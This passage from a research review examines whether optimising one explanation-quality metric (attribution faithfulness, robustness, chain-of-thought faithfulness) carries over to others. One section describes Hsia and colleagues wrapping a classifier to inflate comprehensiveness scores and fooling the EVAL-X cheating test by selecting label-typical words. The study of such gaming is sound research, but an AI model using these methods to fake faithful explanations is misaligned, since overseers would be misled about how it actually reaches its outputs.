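| Number of methods | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity, robustness-tuned | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Maximum sensitivity, robustness-tuned | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
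| Infidelity, infidelity-tuned | 2.69 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| Faithfulness correlation, infidelity-tuned | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With exact optimisation, adding a candidate method can't worsen the tuned metric, since the solver can give that method a weight of zero. It can still worsen the held-out metrics, but here they mostly followed the tuned ones, apart from a drop of 0.01 in faithfulness correlation when the seventh method was added.

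Nearly all of the improvement came with the third method, guided backpropagation. It accounts for 0.09 of the 0.11 total fall in average sensitivity and 0.23 of the 0.26 fall in infidelity. The experiment added the methods in only one order, so it can't separate the benefit of having a third method from the benefit of using guided backpropagation in particular.

A second comparison, again on 100 images, varied the type of method. Mixing three perturbation methods gave steadier explanations than mixing three gradient methods (average sensitivity 0.49 against 0.65) but less faithful ones (infidelity 2.92 against 2.82). Mixing all six gave an average sensitivity of 0.46 and an infidelity of 2.76. The mixtures were tuned separately for each metric, so no single set of weights achieved both scores. The paper does not report a plain average of the methods for either comparison.

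### How much could be noise?

The tables report averages over the images without standard errors or significance tests. This matters little for large changes in the same direction on all five networks, such as those in maximum sensitivity, but more for the small losses on the convolutional networks, where robustness tuning raised infidelity by 1 per cent or less. "No transfer" may describe those results better than "harm", although faithfulness correlation fell more, by 4 to 8 per cent.

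Infidelity in particular can be too noisy to separate methods. *FRInGe* (2026) compares a new version of Integrated Gradients with ten other methods on six networks, and it does report intervals. Many of the infidelity intervals overlap, and the paper warns against treating the ranking as a clear separation.

Overlapping intervals don't show whether two mixtures really differ, because every mixture explains the same images. An evaluator can compare the mixtures image by image, which removes the variation between easy and hard images, so even a small difference may be quite certain. The published tables don't give scores for individual images, so readers can't tell which small differences are real.

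Some metrics were also tested more widely than others. Decker and colleagues write that four additional datasets confirm all their findings, but the tables for those datasets contain only sensitivity, infidelity and faithfulness correlation. The tables also leave out the robustness-tuned mixture from the faithfulness results and the infidelity-tuned mixture from the robustness results, so they can't show whether tuning for one property improves the other. The evidence on ROAD, relative stability and changed filling comes from one network and one dataset.

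### Guided backpropagation and the missing checks

No experiment reports a localisation score or a randomisation check for a mixture.

The missing randomisation check is the more serious gap because critics have long argued that heatmaps from guided backpropagation depend too little on what the network learned. This method computes a gradient but discards negative signals at the network's layers on the way back. Its success on some specially built tasks makes the criticism less general, but doesn't show that it would pass the check on ImageNet.

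Robustness tuning could favour methods that respond little to the model's parameters. A heatmap that mostly traces the outlines in a photograph can stay steady under slight noise because the outlines hardly move. Guided backpropagation was the steadiest single method on VGG16, AlexNet and ResNet18. If the solver gave it 70 per cent of the weight, and its heatmaps didn't change at all when the parameters were randomised, then 70 per cent of the mixture would stay the same after everything the model had learned was erased, and neither sensitivity metric would show the problem.

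To address this concern, *Feature salience* (2026) compares five attribution methods with an edge filter and the raw image, neither of which uses the model. A mixture that scored no better than an edge filter on ROAD would be hard to defend as an explanation of the network, even if it were stable.

However, guided backpropagation did well on several faithfulness metrics on ResNet18, and on ROAD it was the best single method when only 10 per cent of the pixels were removed. These results may not hold in other settings. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) ranked 15 methods on ImageNet by ten faithfulness metrics, and guided backpropagation's average rank was between 10.3 and 11.4 on the three networks, which is below the middle. Outlines can also matter to a classifier, so removing them may lower its output even if the heatmap that highlighted them depends little on the model.

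The near transfer on robustness doesn't depend on guided backpropagation. Decker and colleagues left that method out for MLP-Mixer, where maximum sensitivity still fell by 26 per cent, and the results on the four smaller datasets don't include it either. The only test of transfer from robustness to ROAD did include guided backpropagation, so that transfer could depend on it.

### Later work

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest later test, in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, combines versions of Integrated Gradients that use different reference images, rather than combining different methods. It weights each version in inverse proportion to the number of pixels that must be masked, in order of importance, to halve the model's output. The comparison method, Expected Gradients, weights all six references equally, so it serves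 as the plain average.

On seven networks, the weighted version lowered the area under the deletion curve from 0.058 to 0.043 on average. Deletion is close to the score that set the weights, so at best this shows that the improvement carries over to a similar metric. More notably, the overlap between the top-ranked pixels and the object's outline, as marked by people, rose from 0.407 to 0.455. Both metrics improved on every network, and all 14 paired tests gave a p-value below 0.05. Because paired tests compare results image by image, they can detect an improvement that is small relative to the variation across images. On DenseNet121, deletion improved by 0.020 and the standard deviation across images was more than four times that, yet the p-value was below 0.001.

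This is better evidence of transfer to a different kind of metric than the 2024 tables, because it has the right baseline and a measure of uncertainty. It is still narrow, because overlap with an object measures agreement with people, not faithfulness, and the experiment used only images that the model classified correctly. Some of the gain may again come from giving bad candidates less weight, as dropping the references with very low weights gave practically the same scores (0.042 and 0.456).

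Gains on one metric can also seem to carry over fully to another when the settings being compared are similar. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists two settings of SmoothGrad, one labelled for localisation and one for faithfulness, which differ only in the amount of noise. They score 0.549 and 0.544 on a localisation metric, with heavily overlapping intervals, and both are well above the plain gradient's 0.481. Their scores on the pixel-removal tests are also almost equal, so choosing by either criterion would have led to nearly the same explanation.

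Other successors provide less evidence about transfer than their results might suggest. Chatterjee and colleagues test no held-out metric, use five or ten instances per dataset, and compare their merged rankings only with the single methods. The merged ranking could fail even on the tuned metrics. On one of the credit datasets, it had the worst average rank for faithfulness under one weighting procedure and tied for worst under the other, although the method was supposed to prevent this.

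*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) studies models that label every pixel of an image. Its method combines a gradient map with a map of the effects of altering regions of the image. The combination beat both gradient baselines in every completed run on deletion, which removes pixels. Deletion measures the same kind of evidence that the altered regions supply. But on insertion, which adds pixels back, one of the gradient baselines scored highest on both datasets.

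## What happens when optimisation is stronger than choosing weights?

A search over whole attributions can rank the features in any order, so it can reach scores that no mixture of existing methods achieves. It can also find attributions that no sensible method would produce.

### Searching for the best ranking

People usually build an explainer around some idea of importance, such as LIME's linear fit, and then score it on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) asks why they don't search directly for the explanation that scores best, which would be simpler if those scores measure quality. For some metrics, an existing method already achieves the best possible score. Occlusion scores each word by the drop in output when that word is removed, so its rank correlation with those drops is always 1.

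Their target is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, with both averaged over every cut-off from no words to all $L$ of them. The model's probability for the full text cancels out, which leaves

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big(f(r_l) - f(x\setminus r_l)\big)$$

where $r_l$ is the set of the $l$ top-ranked words. The score is high when the top words alone support the prediction and the remaining words don't.

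The film-review sentences have 19 words on average, which allows about $1.2\times10^{17}$ rankings. Beam search starts with each word in first place, then repeatedly extends every partial ranking by each remaining word and keeps the best 100, until all words are ranked. It can compare partial rankings because the top $l$ words determine the first terms of the sum, whatever the order of the rest. For 19 words, the search evaluates fewer than 20,000 partial rankings.

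| | LIME | SHAP | Occlusion | Beam search | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.682 | 0.612 | 0.509 | **0.740** | 0.218 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.040 | **0.020** | 0.212 |
| Share of words removed before the label flips (lower is better) | 28.1% | 36.1% | 40.6% | **25.2%** | 72.3% |
| Texts whose label flips when the top word goes (higher is better) | 25.5% | 23.0% | **26.4%** | 25.0% | 3.4% |
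| Rank correlation with single-word drops (higher is better) | 0.527 | 0.369 | **1.000** | 0.438 | 0.004 |

Beam search took slightly less time than LIME. A version that kept only one partial ranking at each step still beat LIME on the target and ran more than ten times faster.

The search targeted only the metrics in the top two rows. Compared with LIME, the strongest of the usual explainers on the target, it improved the share of words removed before the label flips. That metric also removes words in ranked order, so it is close to comprehensiveness. The other two held-out metrics got slightly or moderately worse. Zhou and Shah also tried a rank correlation based on adding words back, but concluded that it was flawed after random explanations scored best on it.

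They say that their results largely dispel the worry about Goodhart's law. The searched explanations didn't collapse on the other metrics. They beat LIME on the target metrics and one closely related metric, but did worse than LIME on two others, which is only modest support for the idea that the gain carries over.

The search might rank a word highly because deleting it from one particular fragment of the sentence happens to confuse the model. If so, small changes to the ranking should ruin the score. When Zhou and Shah added random noise to the ranks, the explanations found by search lost comprehensiveness slightly faster than the others but stayed ahead even after many words had swapped places.

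For the other check, they randomised the labels and inserted text that revealed them, so an accurate model had to rely on the insertions. When only the positive reviews received an inserted sentence, the search placed 92 per cent of the inserted words among its top ranks, against 84 per cent for LIME. When both classes received one, LIME did better, by 72 per cent to 67. Zhou and Shah have a good explanation for the difference. In the one-sided case, deleting the insertion turns a positive review into an ordinary negative one, which changes the prediction, and the target score is high for deletions that do this. In the two-sided case, deleting it doesn't produce an example of the other class. The search therefore did best where the known answer was also what its target score favours.

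### Scores on inputs the model never learned from

The search evaluates thousands of sentences with words missing, a kind of input absent from the film-review model's training data. Other researchers had already objected that nobody can tell whether the lost information or the strange input causes a drop in output. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal think this objection needs strengthening. For one trained model, removing the words undoubtedly caused the drop.

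Their own argument is that people expect a word's score to reflect what the model learned about that word from its data. On inputs unlike the training data, however, the model's output depends heavily on chance factors such as the random starting values of the parameters.

Their example is a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. To "remove" a word, the evaluator replaces it with a mask symbol that never occurs in training. Suppose two models trained from different random starting points both give "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. The importance of "great" is then 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, even if the two models agree on every real word.

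Hase and colleagues propose also training the model on incomplete texts. For each training text, they add a copy that has the same label but 50 to 95 per cent of its words hidden. Over six datasets, accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 percentage points on average, while accuracy on texts with hidden words rose by as much as 22.9 points.

They then compared several ways of finding explanations, usually allowing each 1,000 passes through the model. One was random search, which tries random subsets of words and keeps the one with the best score. On sufficiency, it beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. Only a local search consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random subsets and moves to a neighbouring subset whenever the score improves.

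Comprehensiveness scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, were much lower for models trained on incomplete texts. With ordinary models, LIME scored 52.0, random search 55.8 and local search 72.8 (in percentage points). With models trained on incomplete texts, the scores were 36.3, 31.6 and 47.8. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to find a subset of words that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1 when the inputs are unfamiliar.

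Part of the fall may have a simpler cause, which is that the extra training teaches a model to keep its prediction when most of the words are missing, and this directly lowers comprehensiveness. Either way, a comprehensiveness score of 73 can't depend on the explanation alone if changing how the model handles fragments removes a third of it.

Local search still beat LIME on comprehensiveness in four of five datasets after the extra training, so its advantage didn't depend entirely on unfamiliar inputs. Hase and colleagues conclude that people should feel comfortable optimising these metrics once the model has learned to handle incomplete texts. But they judged each search on the metric it optimised, so their experiments don't show whether the gain carries over to any other metric.

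### An unrestrained search on images

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) ran a stronger search that optimised insertion, and they also reported deletion, which the search didn't optimise. Insertion starts from a blank image, adds pixels in order of importance and averages the model's probability for the class along the way. The method uses gradients to adjust five nested masks, each showing a different share of the image, and averages them into a heatmap.

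| ImageNet | Insertion, VGG16 (higher is better) | Deletion, VGG16 (lower is better) | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.154 | 0.065 |
| Unconstrained search | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.849 | 0.207 |
| Constrained search | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.626 | 0.093 |

The unconstrained search had by far the best insertion score of any method tested, and the worst deletion score. The two metrics already conflicted among ordinary methods, since Integrated Gradients was best on deletion and worst on insertion. Searching strongly on one metric made the conflict much worse.

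The search did well on insertion by finding patterns of visible pixels that produced the right output in an unusual way. When Zhang and McMillan ran the search on an all-black image, which contains no evidence for any class, it still found patterns that convolutional networks assigned to the requested class in 93 to 100 per cent of cases.

For each photograph, they also switched off the network's internal channels that mattered most to the original prediction, one at a time, until the class probability had halved. Then they repeated the insertion test with those channels still off. The unconstrained heatmaps kept about 80 per cent of their insertion score, while the other methods compared kept 36 to 46 per cent. So the unconstrained heatmaps' high scores came mostly from parts of the network that had contributed little to the prediction the heatmap was supposed to explain.

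The constrained search uses the same target but blocks some of the updates. The version in the table does not let the search increase the activity of a unit that was inactive on the original photograph. On ResNet50, this version kept only 22 per cent of the unconstrained search's insertion gain over Grad-CAM, but it improved deletion from Grad-CAM's 0.139 to 0.093, whereas the unconstrained search made deletion worse. Zhang and McMillan tested four versions of the constraint. All four beat Grad-CAM on deletion on ResNet50, but only two did on VGG16, so the choice of constraint matters. Choosing it by its deletion score would turn deletion into a tuned metric.

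These results come from blank fillings, mostly flat colours. Zhang and McMillan note that more natural fillings, such as ROAD's, might leave less room for such patterns.

A search can also improve insertion and deletion together. In *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) divide an image into regions and rank them with a greedy search that looks for important and unimportant regions at the same time. They report average improvements of 36.3 per cent on insertion and 39.6 per cent on deletion. Ranking whole regions leaves much less freedom than adjusting single pixels, which may be why deletion didn't get worse. However, one of the four parts of their objective is the model's confidence in its prediction, which insertion and deletion also track, so both metrics are close to what the search optimises.

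### Properties as loss functions

A search needs thousands of trials because removing words or pixels gives an awkward objective. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, choose definitions that are easier to optimise. They write each desired property as a loss and minimise a weighted sum. With faithfulness and robustness alone, and the attributions $w_1, w_2, \dots$ of all the inputs chosen together, the sum is

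$$\lambda_F\sum_n\lVert w_n-\nabla f(x_n)\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_R\sum_{n<n'}S_{nn'}\lVert w_n-w_{n'}\rVert^2$$

The first part measures how far each attribution is from the gradient. The second measures how much the attributions differ between inputs, with $S_{nn'}$ giving more weight to similar pairs. Both use squared differences, so this is a quadratic programme like the one for tuned weights, except that the optimisation now chooses every score of every attribution. Further terms can favour few non-zero scores or similar scores for neighbouring pixels. When the inputs aren't known in advance, a Gaussian process (a statistical method for estimating a function from sample points) gives an approximate solution.

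Suppose a model has one feature, its gradients at two inputs are 6 and 0, and $S$ and both weights are 1. The best attributions are then 4 and 2. Each is 2 away from its gradient, and the gap between them is 2 instead of 6. As the weight on robustness grows, both approach 3, which is a constant attribution, and the user can see exactly how much faithfulness is lost with each increase.

Existing methods don't offer such control. Tadesse and colleagues found that for the function $x^3$, more smoothing with SmoothGrad reduced faithfulness without any gain in robustness. The gradient is $3x^2$, and averaging it over normally distributed noise with variance $\delta^2$ gives $3x^2+3\delta^2$. Smoothing therefore raises every attribution by $3\delta^2$, which moves it away from the gradient but leaves the differences between attributions unchanged.

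They also compared their method with the tuned mixtures of Decker and colleagues, with three versions of SmoothGrad and three of LIME as candidates. The mixtures covered a smaller range of trade-offs and were sometimes clearly worse on both properties, as expected when the candidates are poor.

All of these comparisons use the properties that the method optimises. Faithfulness is defined so that the gradient gets a perfect score, even though its infidelity can be high, as it was for $x_1x_2$ when the evaluator removed both features. Zhou and Shah point out that anyone can turn a favourite explainer into a metric by scoring other explanations on their distance from it. Gradient matching is a metric of this kind, so a low loss is little evidence that an explanation is good unless one already accepts the gradient as the right answer.

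The choice of robustness metric also matters. Tadesse and colleagues wrote that different definitions of a property led to similar explanations. Several of the same researchers later tested this directly in *Optimizing Explanations* (Raedler, Tadesse and colleagues) and, contrary to their expectations, reported the opposite. With faithfulness held constant, different robustness metrics could produce very different explanations, especially when the inputs had many features. Some explanations were locally inconsistent even though they achieved the requested trade-off.

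Raedler and colleagues trace the problem to metrics that score the whole set of explanations at once instead of each point. The loss above can be such a metric. In their main experiments, Tadesse and colleagues gave every pair of inputs the same similarity, so differences between close neighbours counted no more than differences between distant inputs. Explanations that are optimal under that loss need not be steady from one input to the next, which is what most people mean by robustness. This is a serious problem for transfer because it arises even between metrics that share a name and a purpose.

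### Training on ten metrics at once

If one metric is a risky target, an obvious remedy is to use many. *DeepFaith* trains a neural network to produce attributions directly. Guo and colleagues run up to 14 existing methods on each input, drop near-duplicates, score the remaining explanations on ten faithfulness metrics, and discard any that fall in roughly the bottom 13 to 22 per cent on any metric. The network learns to imitate the explanations that are left, and training then shifts gradually towards making the summed scores of removed features correlate with the change in the explained model's output.

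The paper proves that one attribution can be optimal on all ten metrics, assuming that some attribution has the best possible correlation for every choice of removed sets. When features interact, there may be no such attribution. In the four-feature model of Shanklin and colleagues, features 1 and 2 have the largest effects when removed alone, so they must get the highest scores. But removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the output more than removing features 1 and 2 together, so no list of scores gets both comparisons right.

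*DeepFaith* had the best average rank, or tied for it, on all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The ranks are based on the same ten metrics used to filter the training explanations, and one of those metrics, faithfulness correlation, is essentially the second training goal. The network generalised to new inputs, but no metric was held out.

Even among the ten metrics, the gains were uneven. For one film-review model, *DeepFaith* ranked first on average but eighth of nine on a correlation-based version of infidelity, where it scored 0.038 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.324. The published appendix also gives identical scores for two different tasks, so at least one table must be wrong.

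On retinal scans, a network trained only for correlation scored higher on faithfulness correlation than one trained only to imitate (0.101 against 0.032), but did far worse on deletion, where lower is better (0.830 against 0.463). Guo and colleagues say that training for correlation alone failed to converge, so the worse deletion score may reflect a badly trained network more than a conflict between the metrics. The network trained for both goals beat the other two on both metrics.

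### Higher scores for the same explanation

In all these cases the attribution changed. Hsia and colleagues instead wrapped a text classifier so that only its answers to texts with words removed changed. When a detector finds that only the explanation is left, the wrapper outputs full confidence in the original label, and when the explanation is missing, it outputs zero confidence in that label.

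On film reviews, with the model's attention weights as the explanation, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The detector recognised ordinary texts 99 per cent of the time, so the predictions and explanations hardly changed. After losing the 10 per cent of words that the explanation ranked highest, the original classifier was still 82 per cent confident, while the modified one was less than 1 per cent confident.

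Random explanations went from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved with the unaltered classifier. (The paper prints the same random-explanation scores for a second dataset, so one row may be a copying error. Its separate confidence figures show the same effect on film reviews, with confidence after random removal falling from 95 to 3 per cent.)

Such gains have a limit. If the classifier's confidence in the full text is $c$, comprehensiveness can't exceed $c$. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, and then it can't exceed $1-c$. The sum of the two scores therefore can't exceed 1. On BoolQ, the wrapper raised LIME's total from 0.16 to 1.00, the maximum.

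They also defeated EVAL-X, a test designed to catch a different kind of cheating. Some systems first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone. Such a system can cheat by selecting a full stop when it predicts "positive" and a comma when it predicts "negative", so that the selected mark reveals the label without explaining it. EVAL-X trains a separate model on texts with random words hidden, then uses it to predict the true label from the selected words. This model wasn't trained on the code, so its accuracy should drop sharply when the selection is only a punctuation mark.

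The weakness is that a code can use words from which EVAL-X can predict the label. Hsia and colleagues counted how often each word occurs in positive and negative reviews. Once the system had predicted a label, they selected the words in the review most typical of that label. With ten words, EVAL-X reached 83.7 per cent accuracy, close enough to the system's 92.5 per cent to pass the test, even though the selection used no information about how the classifier had reached its prediction. Someone with access to EVAL-X can do even better by searching for a single word that makes it output the desired label.

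These selections would probably look convincing to a reader, because people expect to see words typical of negative reviews highlighted in a negative review. EVAL-X checks whether the words reveal the label, which they can do even if the classifier didn't use them.

### What honest tuning and retraining can avoid

An obvious objection to the wrapper experiment is that honest tuning doesn't change the model. The detector might also fail, as Hsia and colleagues acknowledge, if the evaluator filled the gaps so naturally that altered texts looked ordinary.

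This reply works against the wrapper but applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The code that fooled EVAL-X changed only which words were selected, and Zhang and McMillan didn't alter their networks either. Their search found weaknesses that were already there. A stronger search has far more chances to find such weaknesses than choosing weights for a handful of fixed attributions does.

Hsia and colleagues also argue that it is fair to subject a metric to hard optimisation. They say that benchmarks exist to attract such efforts, which lead to real progress when the benchmark is good, as happened with image recognition on ImageNet.

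Another response is to retrain the model so that altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. The standard version, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the top-ranked features from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the rest, and measures its accuracy. If the attributions found the important features, accuracy should be low. However, Rong and colleagues showed that the holes left by removed pixels can themselves give information away. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues found a further problem in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, which tested three gradient methods on three small datasets with 90 per cent of the pixels removed. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random removal.

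They blame negative scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so features with negative scores stay in the image, and these may be part of the object the model recognised. Suppose a patch of feathers raises the network's raw score for "kite" by 1 and its raw scores for all the other classes by 2. The probability of "kite" then falls, so a correct attribution gives the patch a negative score. Once the other evidence is removed, the retrained network can learn to recognise kites from that patch. Accuracy then stays high, so the attribution does poorly on ROAR even though it is correct.

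Their alternative keeps the top-ranked features and removes the rest, so higher accuracy is better. Under this rule, Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the new test works, because they expected it from theory. This is weaker evidence than a check against a known answer, since it assumes the theory is right about which method is best. Unexpectedly, for SwinT on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients was barely better than random, while a version that also averages over noise did well.

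Retraining takes a lot of computation because it requires attributions for the entire dataset and a new model for each method and each share of removed pixels. Cai and colleagues reduce this computation about a hundredfold by adjusting only the network's final layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time.

A more serious problem is that the retrained model is no longer the one we wanted to explain, and it may use information that the original ignored. Adjusting only the final layer helps with this too, because the rest of the network stays the same. Hase and colleagues add that ROAR can only judge large sets of explanations, not a single one. Retraining scores are therefore hard to tune for, since they need whole sets of explanations and take a lot of computation, and this is an advantage in a held-out metric. However, Cai and colleagues tested only standard gradient methods,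 not attributions optimised for another score.

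## What happens when each metric is optimised in turn and the others are measured?

Decker and colleagues tuned on only two metrics. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller experiment, which they call FaithMATE, in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They tuned on each metric in turn and scored every result on all the others. However, the explanations they studied were chains of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, so their numbers don't apply directly to feature attributions.

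### How FaithMATE works

Sun and colleagues used three small open models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on science and LogiQA on logic. For each question, a model wrote 40 chains of thought, and the researchers picked the best and the worst according to one metric. They then trained the model either to imitate the best (supervised fine-tuning) or to prefer the best to the worst (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and scored the trained model on all six metrics.

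Four of the metrics alter the written reasoning and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. Early Answering cuts the reasoning short, Filler Token replaces it with dots, and Adding Mistake swaps a word for its opposite. A large fall is good on these three because it suggests the answer depended on the reasoning. Paraphrasing rewords part of the reasoning but keeps its meaning, so the best result is no change in the probability.

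CC-SHAP compares two sets of feature attributions, the Shapley values of the question's words for the answer and for the reasoning, and a close match is good. Sun and colleagues used it only for evaluation because it requires so much computation. For the last metric, the parametric one, an evaluator takes each reasoning step in turn, trains a copy of the model to forget its content, and asks that copy the question again. The score is the share of steps for which the answer changes.

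Tuning for each metric produced 12 trained models, one for each combination of three models, two datasets and two training methods. The table, compiled from the published scores, shows how many of the 12 improved on each metric.

| Tuned on | Early Answering | Filler Token | Adding Mistake | Paraphrasing | CC-SHAP | Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | **12** | 10 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
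| Filler Token | 10 | **10** | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Adding Mistake | 8 | 9 | **9** | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Paraphrasing | 10 | 9 | 7 | **12** | 12 | 11 |
| Parametric | 11 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 12 | **12** |

Among the four metrics that alter the reasoning, untuned metrics improved in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If improvements and losses were equally likely, the expected number would be 36. Gains carried over more often than not, but not reliably enough to predict the result for a particular pair of metrics.

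The best metric to tune on depended on the dataset. Tuning on Adding Mistake improved the other three in only 7 of 18 cases on OpenBookQA, the fewest of the four metrics, but in 14 of 18 on LogiQA, the most. Results also varied by model. On OpenBookQA, gains carried over to other metrics in 18 of 24 cases for Llama3.1-8B, but only 14 for Qwen2.5-7B and 13 for Gemma3-4B.

The training method also affected the results. On LogiQA, tuning on Paraphrasing lowered the Adding Mistake score in all three models with supervised fine-tuning but raised it in all three with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning failed to improve the tuned metric in 4 of 30 runs, compared with one for DPO, so some apparent failures to transfer may have occurred because the training didn't work.

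A bigger concern is that the baseline is the untuned model. On OpenBookQA, the trained models answered more questions correctly in every run, whichever metric was used to select the training texts. Training on a model's own reasoning may therefore have a general effect that raises several metrics at once. A control model trained on randomly chosen chains of thought would test for this effect, much as the plain average does for tuned mixtures.

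In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained language models to name the word that mattered most to a prediction. The models also got better at blanking out that word and at rewriting the sentence to reverse the prediction, while control models trained only on correct answers often gained little or nothing in faithfulness. But all three tasks test whether the edited text changes the prediction, so the result shows transfer between closely related tasks.

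### Sensitivity against invariance

The clearest conflict in FaithMATE is between Adding Mistake and Paraphrasing. Tuning on Adding Mistake lowered the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 runs. The score fell in all six runs on OpenBookQA but in only two on LogiQA, and one of those two drops was too small to distinguish from zero.

Sun and colleagues suggest that Adding Mistake rewards sensitivity to changes in the text, while Paraphrasing rewards invariance. A model that ignored its own reasoning, the counterpart of the constant attribution, would get a perfect score on Paraphrasing and zero on the other three text-altering metrics. A model that changed its answer after any edit would get the opposite scores. Sun and colleagues also inspected ten cases and found that the paraphrases generally kept the meaning, which makes bad paraphrases a less likely cause of the conflict.

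They also merged pairs of separately tuned models by adding together the changes that training had made to their parameters. This produced some large gains. For Llama3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, the merged model scored 0.38 on Early Answering, compared with 0.15 for the model tuned on Early Answering, 0.17 for the model tuned on Filler Token, and 0.12 for the untuned model.

However, all 18 merged models scored below the untuned model on Paraphrasing, including the nine with a Paraphrasing-tuned model as one of their two parts. Adding two similar changes makes a larger change, so merging may mainly have made the answers more sensitive to any edit.

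### Altering the text or altering the model

The parametric metric exists because deleting a reasoning step from the text doesn't delete the model's knowledge behind it. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) points out that the model may be able to reconstruct the missing step. Gains on one family of metrics were therefore not guaranteed to carry over to the other.

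Tuning on a text-altering metric improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 runs. Filler Token did best. Tuning on it achieved about 83 per cent of the gain from tuning on the parametric metric directly on OpenBookQA, and about 79 per cent on LogiQA. Tuning on Early Answering achieved only 23 per cent of that gain on LogiQA.

Even the 79 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. The parametric score fell in both Gemma3-4B runs, and without two large gains from supervised fine-tuning, the average change would be negative. In one of those two cases, tuning on Filler Token raised the parametric score by 0.103, but tuning on the parametric metric raised it by only 0.081. With exact optimisation, tuning on another metric could not produce the larger gain, so the "direct gain" here is not the maximum possible.

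Sun and colleagues conclude that the relationship is asymmetric and that the parametric metric is the more reliable one to tune on. Tuning on it improved the other five metrics in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. But the LogiQA count leaves out one trained model because it scored very badly on the text-altering metrics, which are among the results the experiment was meant to measure. With that model included, the total across both datasets is 48 of 60, or 80 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for tuning on the other metrics and measuring the parametric one.

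Excluding that model affects the size of the gains even more. On LogiQA, parametric tuning recovers almost 90 per cent of the direct gain on both Early Answering and Filler Token without the model, but only about 45 per cent with it.

Some evidence still favours tuning on the parametric metric. With every run included, this improved the four text-altering metrics in 75 per cent of cases, while tuning on one of those four improved the others in 67 per cent. Asymmetry is much clearer between individual metrics. Tuning on Paraphrasing improved the parametric score in 11 of 12 runs, but tuning on the parametric metric improved Paraphrasing in only 6.

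A metric can also be good to tune on without being a good measure of faithfulness. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) made models forget irrelevant facts or scrambled text instead of the reasoning step, and the parametric scores were still substantial. Part of the score therefore seems to come from side effects of the forgetting. In her later thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) accepts that FaithMATE can show how metrics relate but not which is closest to real faithfulness.

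Two metrics can also both improve on average when each improves on different explanations. For Qwen2.5-7B on OpenBookQA, Sun and colleagues listed the 20 chains of thought with the largest gains on each metric. The list for the parametric metric shared only one to three entries with the list for each text-altering metric.

One of the largest reported gains came from a question about which brake pads stop a car fastest. Before training, the model's reasoning was that dry pads were best, but it chose wet ones. After training, it still chose wet pads, but its reasoning was now that water acts "as a bonding agent", and its Early Answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The new reasoning supports the answer, but that doesn't show that the reasoning caused the answer.

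CC-SHAP improved in 42 of the 48 runs tuned on a text-altering metric, which is encouraging because it works so differently from the metrics used for tuning. But many of these gains were tiny, partly because some models had little room to improve (Llama3.1-8B started at 0.98 out of 1 on LogiQA). No run was tuned on CC-SHAP directly, so its recovered share is unknown.

### Training a model so that attributions agree

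Another experiment comes closer to feature attributions, though it also changes the model. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets both to predict accurately and to make the plain gradient correlate highly with Integrated Gradients. This is called consensus training. They checked whether other attribution methods also agreed more.

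Agreement here means the share of feature pairs that two methods put in the same order, which would be about half for unrelated rankings. On a housing dataset, agreement between the two methods used in training rose from 87 to 96 per cent. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56 to 79 per cent. The second gain was larger partly because that pair had more room to improve.

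As agreement improved, accuracy on the housing data fell from 84.9 to 83.2 per cent, which removed about half of the network's advantage over a linear model. The networks also became more linear, which should increase agreement, because the gradient and Integrated Gradients give identical scores on a linear model. But linearity can't fully explain the gain, because weight decay, a standard technique for keeping a network's parameters small, made networks similarly linear and hardly improved agreement.

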